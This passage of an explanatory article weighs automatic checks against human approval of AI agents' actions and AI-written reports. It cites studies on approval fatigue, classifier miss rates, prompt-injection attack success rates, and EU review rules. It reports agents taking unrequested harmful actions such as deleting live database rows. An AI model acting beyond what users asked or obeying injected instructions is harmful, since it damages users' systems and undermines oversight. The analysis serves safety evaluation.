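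This gate delivers 912 good reports for every 10 bad ones, or about 91 to 1. Holding every report is therefore better if a mistaken release does more than about 91 times as much harm as a mistaken hold. A more accurate gate would raise that threshold.

The same rule can determine whether a gate should fail open or closed. If the gate breaks down, the company knows only that 5% of its reports are defective. With a user present, this is below the 9.1% threshold, so the application can deliver the report with a note that nobody has checked it. When reports go straight to clients, 5% is above the 2.4% threshold, so the application should hold the report even though the clients need it that night.

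Unattended runs may also produce more defective reports, because nobody is there to correct a misunderstanding early. If 100 of the 1,000 reports were defective, the same gate would miss 20 of them, and 2.3% of the delivered reports would be defective. That is just below the 2.4% threshold for reports that go straight to clients. A developer who measured the gate on interactive runs could therefore be too confident in it for overnight runs.

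To use the rule, a developer needs a fair estimate of p, such as the share of similar reports that turned out to be defective. The developer has to check some of the delivered reports as well as the held ones, because otherwise the estimate will leave out the defects that the gate missed.

The calculation also assumes that holding a bad report prevents the damage, but this works only if the person who reads it recognises the defect. If the employee in the third situation spots only half of the defective reports, holding everything takes 31,900 minutes instead of 1,900, and following the gate takes 36,076. Holding everything still takes less time, but nearly all of that time now comes from the 25 bad reports that the employee approves.

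## Is a person a better final check than a machine?

A user who is present can stop a bad action or reject a bad report, but only after noticing the problem. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused a dangerous command about one time in seven, while an automatic check caught nearly nine in ten. There is less evidence on finished reports, and it is more mixed.

### One dangerous command among many

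Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers approved or refused requests to run commands in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

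The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. The other two numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little here. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

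Fatigue seems to be part of the problem. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic says people stop paying attention to requests after approving dozens of them, which it calls approval fatigue. But the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not make people reliable.

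One reason to be careful with this result is that Anthropic was testing a classifier it sells. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a developer about to lose a week of work might read more closely. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Still, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers to match the classifier. The testers also knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful, if anything.

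The result may not apply to reports. A tester decides on a command in a few seconds, often without knowing exactly what it does. Someone reading a report on free bus travel has more time and can ask whether the conclusion makes sense.

### What people approve

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of such requests in real internal use, yet refused most of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's tests.

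Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, about thirteen times the rate for single commands. One likely reason is that a plan is in ordinary language and concerns something the user has an opinion about. Plans also arrive far less often than commands. How often people object therefore seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to review.

However, users may reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they prefer another approach or have thought of a better request. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them.

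A finished report is more like a plan than a command, which is mildly encouraging. But users can often judge a plan by comparing it with what they want, and that comparison won't expose a false statistic in a report. An employee at the transport office could read all of the bus report with interest and still have no reason to doubt that teenagers make up 22% of passengers.

Many users also switch permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. So even in an interactive session, the user may not be reviewing the agent's commands.

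This weakens the case for lighter gating in interactive runs. A user can still supply a missing spreadsheet, but a developer can't assume the user has also checked the work.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action.

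Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%, and auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic examined.

Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Some developers may insist on approving commands themselves because their systems are easier to damage. The grader was also a model, and it may have been wrong about what some users had asked for.

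The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety system flagged 200 of 10,000 manual sessions and 600 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 13 manual sessions would contain serious harm (6.3% of 200), compared with about 14 in auto mode (2.4% of 600), and auto mode would lose its advantage. Anthropic doesn't give the real counts, so we can't tell from its figures how much harm either mode causes per session.

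### How accurate are the automatic checks?

Both companies have published other tests of their action checks. The table converts OpenAI's figures to misses and refusals to make them easier to compare with Anthropic's.

| Check | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Missed 17% |
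| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests to act outside the sandbox at OpenAI | Refused 0.9%, rightly or wrongly |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic attacks using hostile instructions | Missed 0.7% |

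OpenAI's check missed 9.7% of actions that went too far and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic used real cases, which employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, while OpenAI used synthetic ones. The 17% also represents only about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The 0.4% and 0.9% aren't comparable either. Anthropic counted only the harmless actions that its classifier blocked by mistake, while OpenAI counted all refusals, including correct ones. The two checks also review different actions. Auto-review covers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration, it reviews 720 of 10,000 actions and refuses 7. Anthropic's classifier reviews most shell commands, including many that Codex would run inside its sandbox without review.

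The choice of test cases can change a score a lot. Auto-review caught 99.3% of the hostile-instruction attacks in three categories, such as stealing passwords. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they consider most of the extra misses not very serious. OpenAI had no human comparison group, so its results don't show whether Auto-review does better than a user.

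Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to test both products on the same 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions, running each scenario ten times. Three Claude models in auto mode resisted every attack, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison is very weak evidence about the quality of the checks, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models even with permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

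A user knows what their instructions meant, which gives them one real advantage over the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user can catch this kind of mistake if they read the agent's request for approval.

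Anthropic therefore said the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It called the change "arguably a regression" for users who actually check every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. That advice is compatible with the tester study, because occasionally reviewing an important change is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

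### People checking AI-written text

Some of the closest evidence on checking finished text comes from medicine, where clinicians already approve messages and notes that AI has drafted. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

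According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, so only about a quarter to a third caught a given one. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply. The doctors were checking text within their own profession and did roughly twice as well as Anthropic's testers, but most errors still got through. More than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, so the doctors might do worse in daily practice if errors are rarer there.

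Omissions are a separate problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a transcript of a medical consultation and pairs of clinical notes that differed by one fact. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the sound one when the fault was an added or altered fact, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 when the fault was a missing fact.

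The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, but caught neither very often. In other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and radiologists, who had the much easier task of finding missing words, found an average of 61.8%.

Models improve when they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. These rates are close to those of Biro's doctors, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells AI evaluation, but their result does not make model judges look good.

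A person who knows the subject may still be the better check for omissions. The bus report left out the largest study of free travel for teenagers. No transcript lists what such a report should contain, but a transport researcher might remember the study, though an office employee without that background probably would not.

People and models can also differ in how many errors they find. In a five-country study that Fox and colleagues describe, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the reviewer may have flagged harmless wording. The researchers published both figures instead of choosing one, which seems right.

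Human review can work well when the reviewer has a manageable task. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition. But speech recognition often leaves a noticeably odd word, while a language model's errors tend to read smoothly. Editing also takes much longer than answering a permission prompt. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft.

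People don't always accept what an AI offers them. At a large health system in New York, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same reluctance in other live trials, where people had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. Neither result measures how many errors people caught, and a doctor may ignore a draft because a two-line answer is quicker to write. But both suggest that people don't accept everything an AI produces as readily as they approved commands (97%).

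Checking sources is the part of review that people seem most likely to skip. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, surveyed 30 peer reviewers. Of these, 23 admitted that they don't thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, but the result helps explain how thousands of invented references reached published medical papers. Even the specialists in DeepFact judged only 61% of the test claims correctly on their own.

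### What counts as human review in EU law

The European Union's AI Act gives human review a legal effect. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act makes an exception only if the content "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication.

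The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and doesn't require labels on text generated before then, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of an organisation's worldwide annual turnover.

In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that define review fairly strictly. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. Correcting the grammar, giving cursory approval or running an automated review isn't enough. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the person has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

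The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are not legally binding, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) point out in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The Commission planned to adopt them formally only once the translations were ready. By early November, the guidelines' official page described them as adopted and offered more than twenty language versions.

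If the transport office were in the EU, the guidelines would probably have these consequences for the bus report:

| What the office does | Must it label the report? |
|---|---|
| Circulates the report only among its staff | No, because it hasn't published the report |
| Lets the agent post it on a public website after an automatic gate passes it | Yes |
| Has an employee correct the spelling and approve it for the website | Yes |
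| Has a knowledgeable employee check the substance and facts, and takes editorial responsibility | No |
| Does the same, then lets the agent rewrite the conclusion | Yes |

The last case matters for any gate that returns work for revision. To rely on the exception, the office would need to have the employee review the work after the agent's final changes. Many reports fall outside the rule altogether. The Commission's examples include a consultant's advice to a client and a chatbot's news summary for a single user.

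Article 50(4) allows an organisation to publish text that no person has reviewed, as long as it carries a label. If an employee checks the facts in good faith but misses a false figure, that still counts as a review. A check by an automatic gate doesn't count as a review, even if the gate has a better record of finding errors.

Requiring human review is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility than as a rule about accuracy. The guidelines ask for the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be public, so that readers know who answers for the text. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, organisations that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Clicking "approve", as Claude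 Code's users do 97% of the time, would not meet the Commission's standard unless the person had first examined the report.
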